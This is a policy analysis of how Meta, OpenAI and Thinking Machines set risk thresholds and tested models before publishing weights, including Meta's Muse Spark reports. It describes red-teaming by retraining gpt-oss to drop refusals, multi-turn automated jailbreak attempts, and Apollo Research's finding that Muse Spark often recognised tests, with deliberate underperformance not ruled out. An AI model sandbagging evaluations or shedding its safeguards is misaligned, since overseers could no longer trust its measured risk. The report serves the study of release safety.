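Meta wrote in version 1.1 of its framework, from February 2025, that it intended to "continue to openly release models". It dropped that sentence from version 2, dated 7 April 2026, the same month it launched the closed model Muse Spark. Meta still describes sharing weights as beneficial, as long as a release follows the framework's procedures.

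Both versions sort models by how much they could help bring about a "threat scenario", a specific route to catastrophe. In one scenario, a small group with modest skills completes the complex laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon.

| Risk level | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development until adequate safeguards exist | Develop only while risk is acceptable, and deploy only once safeguards reduce it to moderate or lower |
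| High | "Do not release" | Deploy only once safeguards reduce risk to moderate or lower |
| Moderate | Release | Deploy |

Meta's old rule for high-risk models was already partly conditional. Meta wrote "Do not release", but beside those words it told staff to add safeguards that would reduce the risk to moderate levels. Presumably Meta could then release the model, but it did not say so, and elsewhere in the document it wrote that it would not release a high-risk model externally.

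Version 2 of Meta's framework specifies that Meta assigns the risk level before adding safeguards. Staff may deploy a "high" model once they have shown that the safeguards reduce the remaining risk to moderate or lower. Meta could, for example, run a chat service on a model capable of giving dangerous answers about biology, as long as filters and refusals reliably blocked them. OpenAI already had much the same rule for its High level.

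Meta also made the critical level easier to reach. Under version 1.1, a model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". An equally capable model from a rival would therefore have kept Meta's model below the critical level. Under version 2, a model is also critical if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning it could be a material factor in that scenario.

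Meta says in its change log that "substantially contribute" replaces "uniquely enable" at both the high and critical levels. But in version 1.1 the high level required only "significant uplift", which does not seem much harder to reach than a substantial contribution. The stricter wording therefore makes the most difference at the critical level.

The new version also covers more models. Under version 1.1, a frontier model had to exceed the most advanced existing models. Now a model qualifies if it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's earlier models, or if Meta used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with fewer operations than that, but a similar model could still qualify based on its capabilities.

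Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls version 2 of the company's safety framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". That is a fair description of the testing and reporting, since Meta now names the executives responsible and promises a report on each frontier release, whether open or closed. But Meta has also removed the only label that plainly meant staff must not release a model.

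### How Meta would test a model before publishing its weights

Meta sets stricter tests for open weights than for a closed service. When testers check whether safeguards hold, they must assume competent and motivated attackers. These attackers can send cleverly designed requests to any model, but they can retrain it only if its weights are open or Meta lets customers fine-tune it through an API.

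Before publishing weights, Meta also promises to train the model in the dangerous field to estimate the upper limit of what it could do, which is a form of malicious fine-tuning. In the main text of version 1.1, Meta told testers to allow for tools that attackers might add to a model, but did not mention attackers retraining it. Meta must now update its report on a model's risks if it publishes the weights after first offering the model as a closed service.

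The most detailed example concerns hacking. Testers begin with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a single weakly defended machine or solving a self-contained puzzle. They measure pass@10, the probability that the model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

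If the model scores below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates it moderate or lower for these hacking risks. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and does not deploy it until it has completed harder tests.

Suppose a model, given good tools but no retraining, solves each challenge in one category on 10% of attempts. Its pass@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If it does no better in the other categories, Meta can offer it through an ordinary API without testing its hacking ability further. Before deciding whether to publish the weights, Meta retrains the model on hacking tasks, and it now succeeds on 15% of attempts. Its pass@10 is now 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, which is over the limit. Meta can still offer the original model through an API, but it can't publish the weights for now. This is the lower threshold for open weights that Tse and colleagues argued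 for.

The 75% figure only determines whether Meta has to look further. Meta confirms the high rating if, for example, the model breaks into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms in at least one of ten attempts. Working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software would also be enough. Meta counts a flaw as critical if exploiting it could plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss, which takes judgement to decide.

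### What a refusal score proves

Meta gives an example from biology of how well the safeguards on a dangerous model must work. On BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses to give information that could support the development of biological weapons, at least 80% of the model's responses must be refusals or otherwise safe. The minimum is 40% when testers use standard techniques for getting round refusals. Meta may require more if the model is especially capable or the planned release is riskier.

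At these figures, even a closed model would depend heavily on monitoring and account bans. A model that barely met the 40% standard would give an unsafe response to 60% of attacks. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made three would get at least one unsafe response with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse some questions every time. An unsafe response may also be useless in practice.

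Once weights are published, the score is accurate only until someone retrains the model. Many users will never retrain it, so the refusals still have some value. But a single person can remove them and post the altered copy for everyone else.

Meta's rule about attackers suggests that the score should count for little in an open release. If testers have to assume that attackers can retrain the model, they should not credit it with refusals that retraining removes. A model rated high before safeguards would still be rated high after them, and Meta could not publish its weights. On this reading, "Do not release" still applies to open weights, even though Meta has dropped it for closed services.

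Meta could also read its rules more loosely. The 40% standard applies to a "typical adversarial attack portfolio", and Meta does not specify whether that portfolio includes retraining. Meta also lets testers consider what an attack would cost and whether attackers have enough computing power, so testers might conclude that few people could afford to retrain a very large model. That may be true at release but not later, if retraining becomes cheaper.

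Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as Arc Institute did with Evo 2, is more likely to withstand retraining. If it works, the model may never reach the high level, and Meta's test of a retrained version should show whether it worked.

### Duties under European and Californian law

Publishing a framework is no longer entirely voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with one, and to describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers for each major risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

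The passages METR quotes from both texts make no exception for developers that publish weights. They let each developer choose its own thresholds, so they set no level at which weights must stay private. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that wrote a clear rule against releasing certain weights would have to follow it for as long as the rule remained in its framework. This obligation makes such a rule more credible, but it also gives companies a reason not to write one.

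The laws have affected how OpenAI defines serious harm. The document it wrote to comply with them includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while its Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of casualties.

### Vague thresholds and immature tests

Critics complain that the thresholds are too vague to hold a company to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the High threshold for hacking "pretty vague" and said it was very unclear how much assurance about safeguards would be enough. It expressed less concern about misuse of models behind an API, because a company can withdraw them once the misuse is clear. A company cannot withdraw published weights in this way. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the latest version of that framework an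 improvement, but objected that it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

The labs reply that nobody yet knows how to measure these dangers precisely. In 2025 Meta wrote that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to provide "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift", and Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis. In 2024 Anthropic stopped committing to particular tests because they might miss new risks or prove too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

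This is a good reason not to commit permanently to one test result, but a weaker reason to publish no numbers, since Meta published several numbers 14 months after explaining why it could not. A provisional number that a lab later corrects in public is easier to check than a phrase such as "significant uplift".

Unreliable tests also call for more caution with open weights than with an API. One cautious approach is to treat a threshold as reached unless the evidence rules it out. OpenAI says it has sometimes done this. In August 2026, it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. None of the four labs has written such a rule specifically for publishing weights.

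Companies can also revise their thresholds. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page lists four since May 2024. In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

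In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who helped METR develop the original idea explained that one goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A company that had declared a certain kind of model unsafe without particular protections would have to get those protections ready in time. It would feel less pressure to do so if it could change the declaration instead. The research organisation GovAI wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow. But it worried that other developers would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

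Meta and Anthropic both publish a log of their changes, so outsiders can check which rules applied on the day of a release.

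## How did OpenAI and Thinking Machines test models before releasing their weights?

OpenAI first applied its retraining rule for open weights to gpt-oss, a pair of language models with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. It released them on 5 August 2025, and they were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, ran similar tests before releasing its model Inkling in July 2026. Both companies retrained their own models to see what an attacker could do with them, and concluded that publishing the weights would add little to what people could already download.

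### The delays before gpt-oss

Altman announced the plan on 31 March 2025, according to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*. The next day Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, explained that start-ups and developers had told the company they wanted to retrain models for specialised tasks, run them on their own machines and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025).

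OpenAI had planned to release the model in June, but Altman delayed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", as Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* reported. On 11 July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and "review high-risk areas". Gizmodo's *OpenAI hits pause on its Meta killer* (2025) quoted him as saying that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", or retired, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

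The second delay lasted 25 days. OpenAI later published enough about its tests for outsiders to judge what they showed.

### What OpenAI wanted to find out

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, as released, did not reach the High level in any of the areas OpenAI tracks. It then asks two further questions:

- Could attackers retrain the model until it reached High in biology or hacking?
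- Would releasing it significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology?

The question about High concerns absolute risk, and the one about other open-weight models concerns marginal risk. OpenAI answered no to both. If the model could have reached High, OpenAI's framework would have made it hard to publish, because the framework requires safeguards that don't hold once the weights are public. OpenAI did not say whether it would have withheld a model that stayed below High but clearly beat every other open-weight model in biology.

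Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in detail in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company can do little once the weights are out. This reasoning makes sense if the model is clearly below a dangerous level, because the main remaining question is then whether publishing it changes anything. It would be a poor reason to publish a model near that level, since an irreversible decision usually calls for more caution.

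### Retraining gpt-oss to be dangerous

The researchers imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own methods. These were mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

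They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser, and another to solve 264 capture-the-flag hacking challenges.

In biology, OpenAI compared the retrained model with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of its own closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. But in July 2025 it had treated a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology, so its best closed systems were already at the level that gpt-oss had to stay below.

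| Biology test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower | No clear difference |
| Practical know-how that is hard to look up | 63% (80th percentile) | Higher | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 42% (median) | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
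| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Lower | Lower | Clearly higher |

The retrained model knew more than many experts but was worse at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. This weakness matters because a novice is likely to make mistakes in the laboratory and need help correcting them. However, OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps a novice, and no novices took part in this study. Meta's earlier test of Llama 3 came closer to that definition by comparing people planning an attack with and without the model, though planning is easier than laboratory work.

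SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. On that evidence alone, releasing gpt-oss would have slightly increased what open-weight models could do.

Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, too late for SecureBio to include them. OpenAI ran its own comparison and found them competitive with the retrained version of gpt-oss. It cited their progress as the reason gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. Gpt-oss had not changed, so OpenAI's judgment of how much it would add to existing models' capabilities depended partly on the timing of the tests.

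Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss and gave it a browser, but did neither for the three open-weight rivals in their main comparison. Attackers could improve those models too, so the study probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which is an error on the side of caution.

Retraining improved the model's hacking ability much less. On professional-level challenges the retrained model scored 3 points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without help. The retrained model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools, or gave up on promising approaches too soon, problems that had little to do with security.

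The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching downloaded software for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

The study found that gpt-oss was no better at hacking than o3, a closed model that OpenAI considered well below High. Because o3 was the only comparison model for hacking, the study does not show whether gpt-oss was the best open-weight model for attackers.

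Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data and tools were limited, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. Their estimate also reflects mid-2025 methods, and people can apply later ones to the same weights. They correctly assumed that others would remove the model's refusals. CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss without refusals.

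Wallace, Watkins and colleagues wrote in their 2025 paper that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the 2026 conference version, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe the added harm was limited. The earlier wording is better evidence of how OpenAI decided, because it links the tests to the release.

### What METR reviewed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and an outside researcher, Daniel Kang, to review its retraining method before the release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve its public account. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI made it remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft.

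METR read that draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had already retrained in the same way. OpenAI then took the reviewers' advice into account when it retrained gpt-oss, but it accepted only recommendations that concerned testing for catastrophic risks and that it could carry out within 14 working days.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in published laboratory procedures. The older model o3 had already beaten the experts on OpenAI's three other biology tests, so METR thought a model's rating might depend heavily on ProtocolQA.

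An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated what models could do, so OpenAI corrected it and tested every model again. It also trained gpt-oss on more examples of faulty procedures and created the test based on unpublished procedures, which a model could not have seen during training. Following other recommendations, it stated its assumptions about attackers and distinguished between models refusing a task and being unable to do it. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight.

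METR thought OpenAI had only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share or explain them, or say how it had registered them. It may well have set these thresholds before seeing the results, but nobody outside the company can check. In the model card, OpenAI gives 36.4% as an indicative threshold on the new test, but doesn't say how it weighs that test against the others. It published that number along with the results, so the number was *given at the decision*.

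METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI also did not ask it to judge whether the thresholds were justified, or what people with more resources than the imagined attacker might do. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result. An attacker could start from this improved version, even though the company meant no harm. METR's review does not endorse the release, but it is good evidence that OpenAI tried seriously to find the model's limits within a short deadline.

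### Later releases from OpenAI

OpenAI has since published the weights of some specialised models. By April 2026 these included two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, built from gpt-oss to check text against a safety policy, and a small model called circuit-sparsity. OpenAI also released Privacy Filter, which finds and removes personal details in text and can run on developers' own machines, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches Privacy Filter*.

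OpenAI listed nine releases between July and early November 2026, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and described none of them as open-weight. In August 2025, when OpenAI launched the closed GPT-5 two days after the open-weight gpt-oss, AI Frontiers had already described this pattern as an "unspoken consensus" among developers to publish models behind the frontier and keep the best ones closed.

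### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines' Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small accept text, images and audio. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says neither was among the most capable models at the time, so the company mainly asked whether releasing their weights would add "material incremental risk" beyond existing open-weight models. It thought staying behind the most dangerous models was important but not sufficient, so it also considered whether Inkling was easier to use or customise for harm.

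Its own tests covered weapons of mass destruction and hacking, everyday misuse, and harmful prompts in 17 languages. It paired some harmful prompts with innocent ones that looked similar, so that a model could not do well simply by refusing everything. It also gave four outside organisations early access:

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Violations of Thinking Machines' rules for the model |
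| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide |
| FAR.AI | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and with hacking |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage, and awareness of being tested |

Inkling's testers covered more kinds of harm than OpenAI's reviewers had, and they tested the model itself, whereas METR had reviewed OpenAI's method. Thinking Machines reports that the testers did not find abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models or, where relevant, safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models had.

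Determined attackers can remove such safeguards, so Thinking Machines also retrained both models to comply with harmful requests. On its weapons and hacking tests, the altered versions gave no new uplift and were still comparable to other open-weight models. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

After removing gpt-oss's refusals, OpenAI also trained the model to be better at biology and hacking. Thinking Machines describes only training Inkling to comply, although it calls its study an attempt to find the model's worst-case abilities. The difference may be small for hacking, since the extra training barely helped gpt-oss there. It could matter more in biology, where Wallace and colleagues attributed most of gpt-oss's improvement to removing refusals and to the browsing tool, which they had trained the model to use well.

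Thinking Machines also did not define "material" or give a level of danger at which it would withhold a model regardless of how strong its competitors were. It first published its test for Inkling when explaining a release it had already made, so outsiders could not have used the test to predict the decision.

### Widening access in stages

Thinking Machines proposes widening access to future models step by step. A small group could first use a model through an API, then the public could use it while the company monitors for misuse, and eventually anyone might be able to download the weights. Before that last step, the company could let customers retrain the model on its servers through a service such as its Tinker product. Vetted safety researchers could also study the weights directly.

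OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first, so before it released the largest, it could observe only how people used the smaller ones. Under the new proposal, the company would monitor how people used the same model whose weights it might later release. But attackers may behave well while they are monitored and wait for the weights, so the company would learn little about them from a period without observed misuse.

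Releasing a model in stages also gives defenders time. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to the model so they could prepare before its public release. Thinking Machines would like defenders to get a similar head start before it publishes powerful weights.

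Thinking Machines has a business reason to favor the proposal's middle stages, whatever their effect on safety. Customers who retrain models through Tinker are using the company's service, though that does not make the proposal a bad idea.

Thinking Machines called its proposal "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard". The company did not specify what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or what evidence should make it pause. It said it planned to publish a more detailed framework with conditions for access and for stopping.

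### How small increases add up

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified their releases partly by comparing them with the best open-weight models of the day, which can let risk build up over successive releases. Suppose every developer follows such a rule and treats a lead of up to *d* points as immaterial. If the best open-weight model starts with a dangerous-capability score of *s*, then after *n* releases the best score can be as high as

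*s* + *nd*.

If *d* = 4, the middle of the lead that SecureBio measured over DeepSeek R1, and the starting score is 20%, the next five releases could score 24%, 28%, 32%, 36% and 40%. The fifth would exceed 36.4%, the expert score that OpenAI used as a threshold on its new biology test. At six such releases a year, the best score would pass that threshold after ten months. The lead and the threshold come from different tests, so this example only illustrates the mechanism.

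Tightening the rule to *d* = 0 would not completely solve the problem, because tests are imprecise. Some scores in the gpt-oss study had margins of error several points wide. A developer whose model is really 3 points more dangerous may honestly report no difference, and the next developer may do the same.

The formula gives a maximum, and a model that only matches the best existing one doesn't raise the level. But a single careless developer can raise it for everyone, so the rule can depend on the judgement of the least careful company. If, just after the first release, another company published a model that scored 34%, the careful developers' next model could score 38% and still pass.

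The general ability of open-weight models has risen since gpt-oss. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This rise doesn't show how much of the increase in danger came from small steps, but it means that a purely marginal rule now permits much more than it did in August 2025.

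### An absolute ceiling, prepared defenders and matched models

The simplest remedy is a fixed ceiling. With a limit of 36.4% in the example, the fifth release would fail even though it was only 4 points ahead of the fourth. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommended considering absolute as well as marginal risk. OpenAI used its High level as the ceiling for gpt-oss but did not publish exactly where that level was.

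Choosing a ceiling means deciding how much harm the benefits of open weights can justify. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* weighs the two for a model that could help cause pandemics, valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million. At the level of ability it considers, releasing the weights would have to raise GDP by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than releasing the same model with closed weights to make up for the expected deaths. The essay considers a gain that large unlikely, but it also counts a safety benefit, because outside researchers can use open weights to study how to keep AI under control. The answer depends heavily on the estimated number of deaths, which nobody can measure directly.

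A ceiling can rise over time. Thinking Machines argues that a model too dangerous to publish today may become safer to publish once society is better prepared. If better defences raised the ceiling in the example by 2 points with each release, the first release to exceed it would be the ninth instead of the fifth. To keep any release from exceeding it, defences would have to raise the ceiling as fast as the models improve, by 4 points per release.

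Nobody has a common scale for comparing defences with dangerous abilities. Defences also improve at different speeds in different fields, since a company can sometimes patch software within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. Thinking Machines lists how to measure readiness among its unanswered questions. Without such a measure, a developer could cite improved defences to justify almost any release.

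Defenders of the marginal rule reply that withholding a model offers little protection if people can already download an equally dangerous one. AI Frontiers adds that a developer's safeguards are not the only protection. Laboratory suppliers can refuse suspicious orders, for example, and security firms can fix weaknesses. It argues that governments should restrict open models only if they have strong evidence of a serious risk that they cannot reduce at lower cost.

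The reply about matched models is convincing when the models are equal, but it only justifies releasing a model that has no lead, and the example depends on leads of 4 points. Models with equal scores can also differ in who can use them. The larger gpt-oss runs on a single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger and need much more hardware. Wallace and colleagues judged marginal risk by test scores alone, but acknowledged that the ease of running or retraining a model might matter too.

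A fixed baseline would also reveal the gradual increase. OpenAI uses one when it measures help to novices against the tools of 2021. In the example, the fifth release scores 4 points higher than the fourth but 20 points higher than the starting point.

### Could filtering training data help?

These rules all assume that more capable models are more dangerous. If a developer could weaken that link, it could publish better models without reaching the ceiling. Thinking Machines thinks this may be possible in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is specific experimental findings. A model may learn these from a limited number of documents, which the developer could remove from its training data.

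It cites *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. The study found that removing documents related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data lowered models' scores on tests of harmful abilities and left unrelated abilities intact. *Deep Ignorance* describes such filtering as a "tamper-resistant" safeguard, meaning that it is hard to undo by retraining.

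OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but had learned from the full datasets. After they removed both models' refusals, the models did about equally well in biology, so halving the data had no substantial effect.

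These results don't necessarily conflict. A dangerous fact may appear in many documents, so a model can still learn it from half of them, whereas thorough filtering might remove every copy. The comparison with o4-mini tested the effect of using less biology data, so it provides little evidence about removing the most dangerous documents completely. Wallace and colleagues also saw a possible advantage in their result, since attackers might gain little from training gpt-oss on more biology data. But they wrote elsewhere in the paper that restoring the filtered documents could make the model more capable.

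Even after thorough filtering, a capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge by reasoning, and dangerous biology is hard to separate from ordinary biology. A model with a web browser can also look up any missing information that is online. Filtering has no effect on unfiltered models that people have already downloaded.

Filtering the training data is also less promising as a safeguard against hacking. gpt-oss's failures at hacking challenges came mostly from weaknesses that would also hamper it in ordinary office or programming work. A developer that fixes those weaknesses to build a better assistant will probably also make the model better at hacking, even if it removes every document about hacking from the training data.

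## Why did Meta withhold Muse Spark and then release a version of it?

OpenAI tested gpt-oss by retraining it before publishing its weights, and Meta included a similar test in its safety framework dated 7 April 2026. The next day, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its Superintelligence Labs. Meta did not yet need the test because it kept the model's weights private. On 15 October, it published the weights of a later version as Muse Spark Open.

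| Date (2026) | Release | How people could get it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Meta's assistant, plus an API preview for chosen partners |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | The assistant and a paid API |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at first |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Downloadable weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed, with no decision announced about the weights |
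| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Paid API and Meta's coding tool |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Downloadable weights, Meta's own licence |

### The closed launch

In April, people could use Muse Spark only through Meta AI, the company's assistant, or through a "private preview" of the API if Meta had picked them for it. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made the model even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). So Meta had prepared the public for a later open release without committing to one.

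Many developers had built projects on Llama, and *Life After Llama* reported that the closed launch worried them.

Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta in 2025 to lead its AI work, first spoke publicly about Muse Spark in May, in Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*. According to a second-hand quotation from that month, he called the model "not suitable for open sourcing". On its own, that phrase could mean that the model was too dangerous, that it depended on Meta's other systems, or that Meta preferred to sell it.

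Meta had no general API to protect in April, but it opened one in July with Muse Spark 1.1, charging $1.25 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Wang said that even a slice of this market "can be a very meaningful business even for Meta at our scale" (Heath, 2026, *Why Meta is selling AI models now*). Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that selling access was not Meta's business no longer applied.

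### What the April safety report tested

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. In it, Meta rated the model "high" for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Muse Spark did well enough on the tests that the testers could not rule out that it could help someone cause a catastrophe, though they had not shown that it could. Meta concluded that its safeguards brought the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower", as its framework requires.

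Some of the tests covered ordinary science that can also serve a weapons programme. On ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures, Muse Spark scored 87.3%, compared with 77.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 89.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other tests covered what Meta calls bottlenecks, the difficult steps in making a working weapon. On these tests, Meta compared Muse Spark with three open models it did not name.

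| Bottleneck test (score, %) | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Muse Spark was far ahead of two of the open models but roughly level with model A. Its lead over A in chemistry may be smaller than it looks, because both percentages are consistent with a 15-question test on which Muse Spark answered ten correctly and model A eight. If a release is judged only by what it adds to the models people can already download, publishing Muse Spark in April would have added little in biology and perhaps something in chemistry.

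Meta's safeguards were refusals, systems to detect and deter people who repeatedly tried to misuse the model, and monitoring of users' behaviour over longer periods. Muse Spark scored 98.0% on BioTIER, a biology refusal test for which Meta's framework gives 80% as an example of a minimum. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.4%, GPT-5.4 75.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.2%. Meta ran this test on the deployed system, so the score could include the effect of filters outside the model.

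Muse Spark did less well against persistent attackers. Another AI model, adapting its requests over several turns of conversation, got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. These were general content rules, so the result does not measure how easily someone could get help with a weapon.

Meta rated the hacking risk "moderate or lower" even without safeguards. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, on the first attempt, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.0%. Muse Spark scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a harder test with ten scenarios. The harder test probably mattered more for the rating, because Meta's framework sets its first limit at 75% success within ten attempts, and a model that solves 65% of challenges on the first attempt could well exceed that limit.

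Apollo Research tested Muse Spark before launch and found that it recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. A model that recognised a dangerous-capability test and deliberately did badly on it would look safer than it was. Meta checked for this and reported that Muse Spark hardly ever mentioned being tested during its dangerous-capability tests. Meta found too little evidence to conclude that the model was underperforming on purpose, but said it could not rule out that the model was doing so cleverly enough to make its results look credible.

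These results all support a decision about a closed service. Meta described the remaining risk as acceptable for "Muse Spark's deployment within Meta AI", where users had no access to the weights and could not retrain the model. Meta's framework therefore did not require tests of malicious fine-tuning, and none of the report's section headings mentions it. The "moderate or lower" rating relied on safeguards that releasing the weights would weaken or remove, so it is not evidence about the risk of an open release.

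### Muse Spark 1.1 was more capable

In June, Meta (2026) found the same safeguards adequate for a version called Muse Spark Contemplating. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, kept the "high" rating for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and this time Meta could not rule out a "high" rating for hacking either.

| Test (%) | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
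| Errors in laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 87.3 | 88.0 |
| Use of biological design tools | 39.2 | 55.2 |
| Hacking challenges solved at the first attempt (Cybench) | 65.4 | 92.9 |
| Safe responses to dangerous biology questions (BioTIER) | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Successful attacks on its refusals (StrongREJECT v2) | 25.2 | 0.5 |

(These figures come from the July report, which gives lower scores for the first Muse Spark on biological design and on attacks than the April report had.)

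Without safeguards, the model was more dangerous than before, but it had also become much harder to trick into misbehaving. Meta said that with safeguards the remaining risk was still "moderate or lower" in every area. This assessment covered the API, where customers could connect the model to their own tools but Meta could still monitor how they used it.

The July report also covers a "helpful-only" version of the model, which had not gone through refusal training. Meta used it to estimate the model's abilities where the ordinary version might refuse to answer. The results give some idea of what an attacker could do after removing the refusals from published weights, but not of what they could do after also training the model in biology or hacking.

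According to the report's labels, the 97.7% on BioTIER is for the model without outside filters. If so, most refusals come from the weights. That favors an open release to ordinary users, because the model would refuse dangerous biology questions even without Meta's servers.

### Zuckerberg's essay and the promise of open weights

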